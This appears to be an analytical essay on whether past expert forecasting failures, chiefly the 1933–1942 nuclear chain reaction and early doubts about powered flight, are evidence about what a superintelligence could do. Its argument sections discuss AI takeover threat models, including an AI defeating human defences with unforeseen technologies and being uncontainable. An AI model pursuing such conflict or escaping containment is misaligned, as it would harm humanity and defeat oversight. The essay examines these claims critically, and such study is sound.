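# Past Technological Surprises as Evidence About What Superintelligence Could Do

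## The argument and the three conclusions drawn from it

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost all cognitive tasks. In 1964 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (jefftk, 2026) reprints the passage and goes over the rest of Good's paper.

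The argument from past surprise is a common way of reasoning from the history of technology to what a superintelligence could do. Eminent scientists called powered flight and atomic energy impossible, or put them far in the future, shortly before somebody achieved them. Since people at the time failed to foresee those capabilities, perhaps a machine much cleverer than those scientists would have capabilities that nobody today can foresee.

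The argument responds to views that people still hold. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or even whether they are possible, and that if they are, many key technical innovations are still needed. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, discusses milder sceptics, who accept that AI is progressing fast and that machines could in principle do whatever human minds do. They doubt the speed and scale of what others predict, and they begin from the rule that "crazy things rarely happen". Williams sympathises with this view but thinks such sceptics must allow that the other side may be right.

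### The fire alarm essay and Ord's wager

The best-known version of the argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, introduced in the *October 2017 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. He was answering people who thought AGI was too distant for useful safety work and proposed waiting for a clearer sign.

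Yudkowsky's title alludes to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing. In later versions, a student alone reacted 75% of the time, and a student sitting with two actors who pretended to be unconcerned reacted only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks that people hold back because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works because it makes leaving socially safe. He expects no event short of a working AGI to do the same for AI.

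History is one of several grounds he gives. He writes that key developments very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to scientists at the centre of the work. His cases are Ernest Rutherford and Enrico Fermi on nuclear energy and Wilbur Wright on flight. He is more interested in the state of mind behind the errors than in the errors themselves. Researchers say "fifty years" when they cannot see how to do something, and they can be in that position fifty years before it happens or two years before. He does not claim that the development always arrives early when somebody says "fifty years", since people also said it when it was true.

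The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is under one hypothesis than under another, and multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose an expert says a technology is fifty years off, and the two hypotheses are that it is two years off and that it is fifty years off. If experts would be equally likely to say this in both cases, the ratio is 1 and a listener should not change the odds. One reader of the essay made a related point with a twenty-sided die. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the roll that ends the game. That forecast is correct but gives no warning, and an expert surprised in this way may have made no mistake in reasoning.

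Yudkowsky gives further reasons to think that AI forecasts are uninformative in this way. The date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, but most commentators have only average knowledge. Researchers also judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the work feels with current tools, and the tools improve. At one conference, after a panel of well-known AI researchers had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked them for the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. He concluded that the confident predictions of "decades" were not based on a model of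 progress.

Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. The surveyors asked some of them when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every task. The aggregate forecasts gave a 50% chance within 121 years for occupations and within 44 years for tasks. He takes the gap as a sign that the respondents could not estimate what they were asked to. Readers replied that the group asked about every occupation had already answered a series of questions about particular occupations, which may have pushed its final answer later.

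Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew on the same cases in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks that could destroy humanity's future. Michael Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to both men, quotes the passage. Ord asks readers to remember how quickly new technologies can arrive, and to be wary when someone calls them impossible or too distant to matter. He says confident denials from eminent scientists give us reason to doubt a technology, "but not to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

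Ord gives some weight to what the experts say, but he objects to what people use it to justify. Suppose a listener starts at even odds that a dangerous technology will arrive, and an expert's denial lowers the probability to one in twenty. To have that effect, the denial must be nineteen times as likely if the technology is not coming as if it is, so it is very good evidence. Relying on it would still be a bad risk when everyone's life is at stake, because there would remain a one in twenty chance that the technology arrives.

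### Two arguments that share their examples

Ord's estimate of the danger from AI has two parts, which help separate two arguments that people often treat as one. In an interview published with the book (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), he put the chance that somebody creates something more intelligent than humanity this century at about 50%. If that happens, he gave humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the remaining 20% gives his 10% risk. The passage about eminent scientists bears on the first number, because it concerns whether and when a technology arrives. For the second, he argues instead that humans, rather than blackbirds or orangutans, control the future of life on Earth because of their cognitive abilities, and that a more intelligent machine would take that advantage away.

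The first argument is about when a technology will arrive, or whether it can, and the second is about what an agent cleverer than us could do that we cannot imagine. A person can accept either and reject the other. Someone who expects superintelligence in three centuries may still think its powers would be beyond what we can imagine, and someone who expects it next year may think its inventions would look fairly familiar. *There's No Fire Alarm* deals almost entirely with the first argument. In it, Yudkowsky even allows that we can sometimes say useful things about a development's consequences without being able to predict when it will come.

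*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, begins with a comparison that illustrates the second argument: if a dog or a chimpanzee has little hope of comprehending human powers, why should humans comprehend those of a superintelligence? The post's reply is that the laws of nature that bind us would also bind a superintelligence. It might refine our physics, but it very probably would not overturn the laws we already know, so its inventions might be better than ours and still recognisable.

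The two arguments are easy to confuse because both can begin with the same mistaken expert. But Rutherford, Fermi and Wright were all talking about a goal they could describe, whereas an unknown unknown is a possibility nobody has thought of. Whether medicine will ever cure the common cold is an open question rather than an unknown unknown, because people can already ask it.

### Four kinds of surprise

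"Surprise" is too broad a term to be useful here unless timing surprises are distinguished from possibility surprises. In a timing surprise, a capability that was already a stated goal arrives much sooner or later than expected, as when parents who hope their daughter will read by six find her reading at four. In a possibility surprise, which is stronger, something that informed people judged impossible turns out to be possible, as when a mechanic pronounces an old car beyond repair and another garage gets it running.

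Some possibility surprises should not have surprised anyone, because there was already an existence proof, an example in nature showing that the feat was physically possible. Birds, for instance, are an existence proof for flight. Human brains are an existence proof for general intelligence, which is one reason Williams's sceptics do not call human-level AI impossible. There is no such example in nature of intelligence far above the human level, so Newport's doubt about whether it is possible at all is harder to dismiss.

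In a method surprise, people reach a known goal by a route nobody had considered. For example, a family locked out of the house tries every door and window, and then the neighbours' small son climbs in through the cat flap. In a kind surprise, a capability appears that nobody had named even as a goal, as when a couple buy a baby monitor and discover that they can listen to the family next door. Of the four types of surprise, only a kind surprise is a full unknown unknown. A method surprise is half of one, because people knew the goal but not the means.

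### The premises and who holds which conclusion

Set out in steps, the argument from past surprise looks like this:

1. Informed people have judged some capabilities impossible or far off, or never thought of them, shortly before those capabilities appeared.
2. They went wrong because they lacked knowledge that came later, and nothing in their own state of mind told them so.
3. Our knowledge is incomplete too, and we have no better inner warning than they had.
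4. So an expert's "impossible" or "far off" is not a safe thing to rely on. This is the modest conclusion.
5. A superintelligence would discover things that human beings have not discovered, and would see uses for them.
6. So a superintelligence should be expected to have some capabilities no one has foreseen. This is the middle conclusion.
7. Some of those capabilities would matter in a conflict with human beings, and no defence that people had prepared or could improvise would stop them.
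8. So those unforeseen capabilities would be enough to defeat human defences. This is the strong conclusion.

Historical cases can directly support the first three lines. Lines 5 and 7 are about superintelligence, which has no past cases, so any support for them must come by analogy or from outside the historical record. The strong conclusion concerns only a superintelligence's ability. Whether it would want a conflict is a separate question with its own literature.

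Ord draws only the modest conclusion in the passage on eminent scientists. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay defends a more sweeping version of it, that nobody can reliably date a breakthrough more than a year or two ahead. The middle conclusion usually appears in passing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, includes "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated" with bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology in its list of destructive technologies that very rapid AI progress might bring. Yudkowsky gives a sharper version of this conclusion in his concept of strong uncontainability. An agent is strongly uncontainable if its best strategies rest on facts we lack, so that we would not recognise them as workable even if we were shown them.

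Yudkowsky also draws the strong conclusion. In his TED talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*), he says he can predict that a smarter AI would win a conflict with humans but not how, just as he can predict that a listener would lose to Stockfish, a leading chess program, but not how. He expects a smarter and uncaring entity to work out "strategies and technologies that can kill us quickly and reliably". He and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make the same case at length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they call the outcome an "easy call" and the details, such as which strange technologies the machine would invent, "hard calls".

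In chess, though, both players know the rules and can consider every legal move, and the loser fails to see which moves win. Stockfish's victory is therefore a method surprise at most. Yudkowsky and Soares may need only a method surprise for their argument, since killing people is a very old goal and a new way to do it would be enough. Their argument also doesn't depend only on unforeseen inventions. They think that even an AI at the level of a "moderately genius human" would outcompete us, because it could copy itself almost at once, while a human adult takes about twenty years to raise, and because it could think much faster than people do and work without rest.

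Even sympathetic readers hesitate at line 7. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group page on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, relays an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Scott Aaronson writes that when the AI in the story builds robot factories and releases self-replicating nanotechnology, part of him protests that there must be practical bottlenecks the story leaves out. A commenter below the post complained that every such scenario comes down to an AI "indistinguishable from magic", but granted that advances on that scale may be impossible to model. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the complaint, and the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6* lists, among the questions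 the chapter answers, whether they are imagining impossible science-fiction technology when even a superintelligence cannot break the laws of physics.

Two more basic objections are to the use of history itself. The first is that the examples are distorted by a selection effect, because they were chosen, or remembered, for having the feature they are used to prove. As Aird points out, anyone who looks for experts who were badly wrong will find a few, whether experts are usually or rarely wrong. The second is that surprise in general is not evidence about any particular capability, so the error of those who ruled out aeroplanes gives no reason to expect a machine that can talk its way past any guard.

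## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1942

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who looked to atoms for power was talking "moonshine". Nine years later Enrico Fermi started the first nuclear reactor, in Chicago. Ord and Yudkowsky both use the case and, like most people who retell it, cover it in a few sentences. The full record is harder to draw a lesson from, because Rutherford was right about the only method he had, and scientists had been arguing about atomic energy since the early 1900s.

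### The argument before the speech

Radioactive elements such as uranium and radium give off energy year after year with no visible fuel. Henri Becquerel discovered this in 1896, and people soon began to imagine uses for it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) follows the debate from 1900, when an American chemist wondered whether discs of radium would light bicycles. In 1903 Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with Rutherford in Montreal, called the earth "a storehouse stuffed with explosives" that perhaps lacked only a detonator. A year later, Rutherford wrote in his textbook that if anyone could control the rate of radioactive decay, a little matter would yield an enormous amount of energy.

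Soddy's work inspired H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities in a war in 1956. Graham Farmelo points out in a lecture on the book that Wells coined the phrase "atomic bombs". Rutherford, who read Wells, told the US National Academy of Sciences in April 1914 that the prospect "does not at present seem at all promising".

By the 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction might release. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.032 in atomic units, and the helium atom they could form weighs about 4. The missing 0.8% of the mass would turn into energy according to Einstein's E = mc². Francis Aston, who measured the weights, said in 1922 that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

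Nobody knew how to release atomic energy, so forecasts varied. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to happen after people had travelled to the moon. Robert Millikan, the head of Caltech, was convinced that the creator had made the world foolproof against such things. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that atomic energy was bound to come, perhaps soon and perhaps in a century.

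### What Rutherford ruled out

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory at Cambridge, fired protons (hydrogen nuclei) at lithium. When a proton entered a lithium nucleus, the nucleus split into two helium nuclei, which flew apart with about 17 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The proton had carried less than 1 MeV. Newspapers saw the energy gain from each split nucleus and promised an end to manual labour.

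Most protons missed, because protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, and because a nucleus is a very small target. By the figures Rutherford used in a 1936 lecture, only about one proton in a hundred million caused a reaction. If each proton carries 1 MeV, the machine uses 100 million MeV to release 17 MeV, or about six million times as much energy as it produces. A larger machine does not help, because every additional reaction requires another hundred million protons. This is as true now as it was in 1933. *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, compares the scheme to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN.

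Whether Rutherford was wrong depends on how much he meant to rule out, and the reports of his speech differ. The London *Times* quoted him as saying, before the sentence about moonshine, that "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way", meaning by proton bombardment. Badash and colleagues quote a version with a broader qualification, limiting the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". *Nature*'s *Atomic Transmutation* (1933) dropped the qualifications and called such hopes "the merest moonshine", though it also predicted that the neutron would prove a very powerful tool of research. In New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933) reported that experiments had proved the hopes to be moonshine.

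One version of his remarks, in a 1939 biography, does include a forecast with no time limit. It quotes him as saying of commercially useful atomic energy that "I believe we are not likely ever to be able to do so". If he said that, he was wrong, and the calculations about protons don't excuse the mistake.

In a 2011 paper in *Physics in Perspective*, quoted in *Advent calendar #23*, the historian of science John Jenkin suggests that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy but deliberately played down the prospect because he foresaw a dreadful weapon and wanted to postpone it. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930, Rutherford privately told Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that work on nuclear transformations might one day matter to the country's defence. In 1916 he had said in public that he hoped nobody would succeed in releasing this energy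 until people had learned to live in peace.

Two other pieces of evidence fit badly with the theory that Rutherford was misleading the public to hide the route to a bomb. Not long after the First World War, he wrote privately to an old friend, the chemist Arthur Smithells, that there was no cause for alarm, since if atomic disintegration were feasible "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". He had no public to mislead in that letter. And in the 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up "new possibilities", if only someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. He would hardly have described the route to a bomb in a lecture if he had been trying to hide it. A simpler reading is that he thought the accelerator was hopeless, was unsure about the neutron, and was annoyed by loose talk in the newspapers.

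Ord mentions Jenkin's theory in a footnote and says his point would hold even if the theory were true, since the public could not trust the leading authority either way. Michael Aird partly agrees in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, but argues that if Rutherford was concealing what he thought, the case is a warning about experts who have a reason to conceal something and weaker evidence about experts in general.

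### Szilard's idea and what it lacked

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had left Berlin after the Reichstag fire and was living in London. He had read Wells's novel in 1932 and regarded it as only fiction. In *Reminiscences*, Szilard (1968) describes reading about Rutherford's speech in the newspapers and brooding on it as he walked about the city. He stopped for a red light at Southampton Row, and as he crossed, it occurred to him that if some element would absorb one neutron and emit two, a large enough mass of it could sustain a nuclear chain reaction.

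Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron only the year before. It weighs about as much as a proton but has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it. Neutrons would therefore hit nuclei more often than charged particles did, but producing them took a lot of energy, and a machine that had to supply all of them would also have used more energy than it released. Szilard's idea was to have the reaction supply them. Each nucleus that split would release the neutrons to split the next, and the experimenter would have to supply only the first few.

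Ord writes that Szilard had the idea "the very next morning" after the speech. The historian Lisa Jardine, in *A Point of View*, notes that Szilard sometimes said he had the idea on 12 September, as soon as he read the report, and sometimes said he worked on the problem for weeks and solved it in early October. She prefers October, partly because he remembered having a heavy cold at the time of the speech. Badash and colleagues suggest that Szilard first went to see Rutherford with a scheme for a chain of charged particles, which would have failed for reasons Rutherford knew well. Szilard told his friend Edward Teller, "I was thrown out of Rutherford's office," and the cool reception may have turned his mind to neutrons.

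Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that could sustain one. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising because the published mass of helium was wrong. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent that set out the idea of a critical mass, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. The first application mentioned uranium and thorium as elements heavy enough to release energy by breaking up, but the final specification relied on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. Patrick Blackett, one of those he approached, told him that he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England. A physicist who turned Szilard away in 1934 would have been rejecting a device that could not work.

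At least two other physicists saw the possibility. In 1934 the Soviet theorist Lev Landau was asked whether nuclear energy was a fantasy. He replied that it seemed so with charged particles, but that if somebody found a reaction that neutrons started and that released more neutrons, "one is all set". Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive nuclear chain reactions when he accepted his Nobel Prize in 1935. Others grew more doubtful. Niels Bohr, probably the most respected nuclear theorist of the decade, said in January 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the goal of usable energy seemed.

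In 1938 Szilard tested indium, his last good candidate, and found that neutrons did not split it either. On 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin were finding out that neutrons split uranium. This is better evidence than the moonshine speech for Yudkowsky's claim that a breakthrough feels equally far off until it is very close, because Szilard gave up even though he had believed in the chain reaction for five years and had every reason to keep looking.

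### Fission and the factor k

Hahn and Strassmann expected to find radium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, but they found barium, which has a little over half of uranium's mass. Hahn wrote to his former colleague Lise Meitner, who had fled to Sweden, and she worked out an explanation with her nephew Otto Frisch. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. An incoming neutron makes the drop wobble and stretch into a dumb-bell, and the positive charges at the two ends push each other apart until the neck breaks. The fragments carry off about 200 million electronvolts, whereas the most energetic chemical reactions release a few electronvolts per molecule.

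When Frisch told Bohr about fission, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" Physicists already had the curves showing that heavy nuclei could release energy by splitting, and Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer responded to the news with what he thought was a proof that fission was impossible. A few hours later he saw the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope, and within minutes he was suggesting that it should release neutrons as well.

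A chain reaction depended on the neutrons released by fission. Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 showed that each fission releases two or three neutrons, and the modern average is about 2.5. Some escape from the uranium, and others are absorbed by impurities or by uranium nuclei that don't split. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. If 40% of them do, k is 2.5 × 0.4 = 1, and the reaction continues at a steady rate.

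If 39.6% of the neutrons cause another fission, each generation has 0.99 times as many neutrons as the one before (k = 0.99), and 1,000 neutrons fall to about 370 after 100 generations and to none after 1,000. If the share is 40.4%, k is 1.01, and the same 1,000 neutrons grow to about 2,700 after 100 generations and about 21 million after 1,000. Teller's illustration in an interview for Web of Stories uses a k of 2, at which one neutron becomes about a thousand after ten generations and about a million after twenty.

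An outsider who sees only the result of a process like a chain reaction gets no warning. When k, the average number of further fissions each fission causes, is 0.9, every burst of neutrons dies away, and the same is true at 0.99. People who can measure k do get a warning, because they can watch it approach 1, the point at which the reaction sustains itself.

Much of the work between 1939 and 1942 went into raising k. Slow neutrons split the rare isotope uranium-235, which makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. The common isotope, uranium-238, tends to absorb neutrons moving at intermediate speeds. The remedy was a moderator, a material whose light nuclei slow neutrons by collision without absorbing many of them. Water slowed them well but absorbed too many. Graphite was better if it was pure enough, and by July 1939 Szilard's calculations for a system of graphite and uranium looked very promising.

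Ten months later, *Scientific American* ran a one-page article by J. Harrington, "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen". It described a French experiment in which neutrons from a large mass of uranium under water dwindled until the reaction stopped. The French team cautioned that this might hold only for their arrangement, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it very likely true in general. A later blog post, *Don't Worry*, explains why this general conclusion was mistaken. The experiment was sound, but engineers could change its conditions, either by adding a better moderator or by using material that fast neutrons would split.

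Fermi's team built dozens of experimental piles of graphite and uranium, first at Columbia University and then in Chicago. On 2 December 1942, in a squash court at the University of Chicago, they started a self-sustaining chain reaction, controlled it and shut it down. Control was possible because a small share of the neutrons from fission come out late, so the reaction grows slowly when each fission causes, on average, barely more than one other. Szilard stayed behind when the crowd left. In a recording at the American Institute of Physics, he recalls shaking Fermi's hand and telling him that the day would go down as a black day in the history of mankind.

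### Fermi's ten per cent

Around the start of February 1939, shortly after news of fission reached America, Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction. He asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague of Fermi's at Columbia, to raise it with Fermi, who replied "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could follow. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

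This account comes from Szilard's memory, more than twenty years later. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* gives Fermi's estimate as "90% confidence" that a uranium chain reaction was impossible. That is a fair conversion, but it leaves out that Fermi made the estimate before anyone had seen fission release neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn observed them on 3 March, using a gram of radium that Szilard had rented with borrowed money, and Fermi confirmed the result with an experiment he designed himself. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently of Szilard and had discussed it in Washington before the conversation with Rabi.

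The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is harder on Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* asks what physical argument he could have had for calling the idea nuts, and suggests that it may just have felt crazy to him. However, the page conflates 1933 with 1939. It goes straight from the traffic light in 1933 to the conversation with Rabi, and has Fermi propose publishing the idea where anyone could read it, including Germany's "new chancellor", Hitler, who by 1939 had been in office for six years. The dates matter because no candidate element was known in 1933. By the time Fermi spoke to Rabi, uranium was a candidate, and his scepticism could rest on a specific unanswered question about its neutrons.

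Yudkowsky's essay also includes a later and more damaging remark, which he believes Fermi made about a year afterwards, that net power from fission was fifty years away, if it was possible at all. That would have been two years before the pile. Yudkowsky acknowledges that he "neglected to keep the citation", so the remark cannot count as evidence until somebody finds the source. He also makes a smaller error in describing Rutherford as dismissing energy from "atomic fission" five years before anyone knew of fission.

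Szilard thought that he and Fermi disagreed mainly about what to do. He said they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and taking precautions. This is Ord's distinction between doubting a technology and betting one's life against it. Rabi made the same point in his answer to Fermi, and it holds even if Fermi's estimate of ten per cent was exactly right.

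### Aird's objections and the replies

Aird agrees with much of what Ord and Yudkowsky conclude, but he thinks the nuclear case supports it less well than they imply. He points out that Rutherford's speech provoked Szilard into looking for a way round it, so it was no coincidence that the idea came the next day, and Rutherford's error is less startling than it sounds. A commenter replied that this makes matters worse, since Rutherford could hardly have foreseen that his dismissal would set off a historic discovery.

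Both of them give Rutherford's Leicester speech too much credit. Szilard's 1933 idea of a chain reaction did not lead Hahn and Strassmann to fission, and once their discovery was known, several people saw the possibility of a chain reaction for themselves. John Dunning, who confirmed fission at Columbia, wrote in his notebook the next day that secondary neutrons would allow a self-perpetuating reaction, something he had been thinking about since the early 1930s. The reactor would probably have come at about the same time without Rutherford's speech. The test of his forecast is the nine years from the speech to the first reactor, not the short gap before Szilard's idea.

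Aird next objects that if Fermi was a good judge, one in ten of the things to which he gave a 10% probability should have happened, and the chain reaction may have been one of them. A single outcome cannot show whether he was a good judge. A forecaster who had said 50% would have given the truth five times the probability that Fermi did, which counts only modestly against Fermi. One critic replies that people heard the words "remote possibility" and not the number, and that for a listener a badly expressed forecast is no better than a wrong one. Aird answers that a listener can ask for the number, as Rabi did. The critic's stronger point is that four years before the pile, Fermi, one of the best nuclear physicists alive, thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. However reasonable he was, the information he needed did not yet exist, and Yudkowsky makes the same point about experts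 in general.

Aird's last objection is to Yudkowsky's remark that most of the world learned of atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima. Aird replies that the war made the work secret. Harry Truman did not hear of the bomb while he was vice-president, and most of those who worked on it did not know what it was for. Newspaper coverage from 1939 supports Aird's explanation. The Washington *Evening Star* put fission on its front page on 28 January, and Luis Alvarez, a physicist at Berkeley, learned of it from the *San Francisco Chronicle*. Badash and colleagues describe the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge that year. But before Hiroshima, the public did not know that a government had spent three years building one.

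The same historians also report that most nuclear physicists in 1939 considered the application too distant to need careful thought, and supposed that if anyone made a weapon, it would be the next generation. This favours Yudkowsky, because the physicists were wrong by decades even though they had read the papers, some had done the experiments, and secrecy did not keep the facts from them.

### The fear of burning the atmosphere

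Some scientists thought atomic energy would never come, but there were always others who feared it would destroy everything. Rutherford joked in 1903 that the right detonator might start a wave of disintegration that turned the whole globe into helium. Aston mentioned in 1922 that all the water on earth might explode at once and make a new star, though he considered the danger too remote to take seriously.

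During the Manhattan Project the worry became more exact. In 1942 Teller asked whether a fission bomb could ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would heat the air around it to temperatures at which nuclei might fuse. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the next layer of air enough to cause fusion there too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who had worked out how stars burn, soon concluded that this could not happen. The full written treatment is the Los Alamos report LA-602, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, which is dated 1946, after the first test.

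The calculation compares how fast hot nitrogen gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy through radiation from its electrons. The reaction can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed a rate far higher than they thought plausible. Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 10 MeV, a temperature of more than a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No bomb then under consideration could heat the air that much. A vastly larger bomb might, but in so large a volume of hot air the electrons would also lose energy by colliding with photons, which would widen the margin. The three physicists still asked for more work on the problem, because the argument was complicated and the experimental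 data were poor.

LA-602 was correct that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, and it had better grounds than the earlier, mistaken claims of impossibility. Rutherford's letter to Smithells appealed to the age of the planet. Frisch reasoned similarly in 1939, when a colleague suggested a chain reaction to him. He thought there must be too few neutrons, because uranium deposits exist and have not blown up. But those deposits were not stacked in blocks of pure graphite, so their failure to explode was little evidence of what an engineer could do. (In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had in fact sustained a slow chain reaction about two billion years ago, when uranium-235 was more plentiful.) LA-602 covered every temperature a bomb might produce, and where its inputs were uncertain it used assumptions that made ignition more likely. A claim of impossibility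 supported in this way deserves much more trust than one from an expert who only knows of no way to do the thing.

### What sort of surprise it was

For most physicists the chain reaction was a timing surprise. They had discussed the goal for forty years, and it arrived a generation before they expected. For Millikan, and for Rutherford if the biography quotes him correctly, it was also a possibility surprise. Some of that surprise should have been avoidable, because radium and the sun were existence proofs that nuclei can release energy on a large scale, though not that people could start and stop a chain reaction.

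The discovery of fission was a method surprise. Landau and Szilard had described the kind of reaction they needed, but neither knew that uranium nuclei would provide it by splitting in two. Hardly anyone except Noddack had considered that a nucleus could split this way.

The chain reaction was not a surprise in kind, since an educated reader in 1933 could have learned about atomic bombs from a popular novel. An article in UnHerd argues that such a reader, knowing that Soddy and Rutherford disagreed, should have been seriously uncertain and somewhat afraid. Vernadsky had already taken that position in 1922. Yudkowsky suspects that the best forecasters of the time were those who said the breakthrough could come tomorrow or could take decades, and Vernadsky came close to saying that.

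The case therefore gives good support to the modest conclusion but little to the middle one, which concerns capabilities that no one has foreseen. A list made in 1933 of every power that science might confer would have included atomic bombs, as well as a detonator that turned the whole earth to helium.

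## Powered flight and the people who said it could not be done

On 17 December 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, Orville and Wilbur Wright made four flights in a powered aeroplane. The longest lasted 59 seconds and covered 852 feet (260 metres). Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who had thought powered flight impossible or decades away "so well rehearsed as to be cliché", but he gives no examples. Yudkowsky links to a list of unsourced quotations. When Michael Aird spot-checked that list for *Failures in technology forecasting?*, the first quotation seemed sound, but he found only other websites repeating the last. The best-known denials survive in their original texts, which often differ from the versions people pass around.

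### What the doubters wrote

Lord Kelvin, the most famous British physicist of his day, supposedly said that "heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible". MacTutor, a history of mathematics website, dates the sentence to 1895, but Today in Science History's *Baron William Thomson Kelvin Quotes* lists it as a misquotation with no known authentic source.

Kelvin gave his real opinion of flight in a letter of 8 December 1896, which Pritchard reproduces in facsimile in *Major B. F. S. Baden-Powell, Honorary Fellow (1860-1937)*. Baden-Powell, an army officer who had gone up more than 100 feet on a kite, was trying to revive the Aeronautical Society, which had fewer than forty members and about five pounds in cash. He invited Kelvin to join, and Kelvin declined, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning". Kelvin did not use the word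 "impossible". The letter is good evidence of what he believed, but it gives no reasons for that belief, so no one can check his reasoning.

Joseph LeConte, a geologist at the University of California, did give an argument, in *Popular Science Monthly* in 1888. No flying animal weighs much more than fifty pounds (23 kilograms), he wrote, so nature must have reached a limit there. He thought animal bodies worked better than any machine people could hope to build, so the same limit must apply to machines. A machine with its engine, fuel and driver would weigh at least three or four hundred pounds, so he concluded that a true flying machine was "physically impossible". This is the plainest of the authentic denials, and its first two steps are wrong. *Quetzalcoatlus*, a flying reptile that palaeontologists discovered in the 1970s, probably weighed 200 kilograms or more, and engines soon outperformed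 muscle.

Simon Newcomb, an astronomer and one of the best-known scientists in America, wrote about flight at greater length. Compilers of bad predictions usually quote him as calling it "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible", and give no source. His authentic statements are in two articles, *Is the Airship Coming?* in *McClure's* magazine (September 1901) and a piece in *The Independent* (22 October 1903) that he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906). In the second article, he wrote that no combination of known substances, known machinery and known forces could make a practicable machine in which people would "fly long distances through the air". He considered this as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

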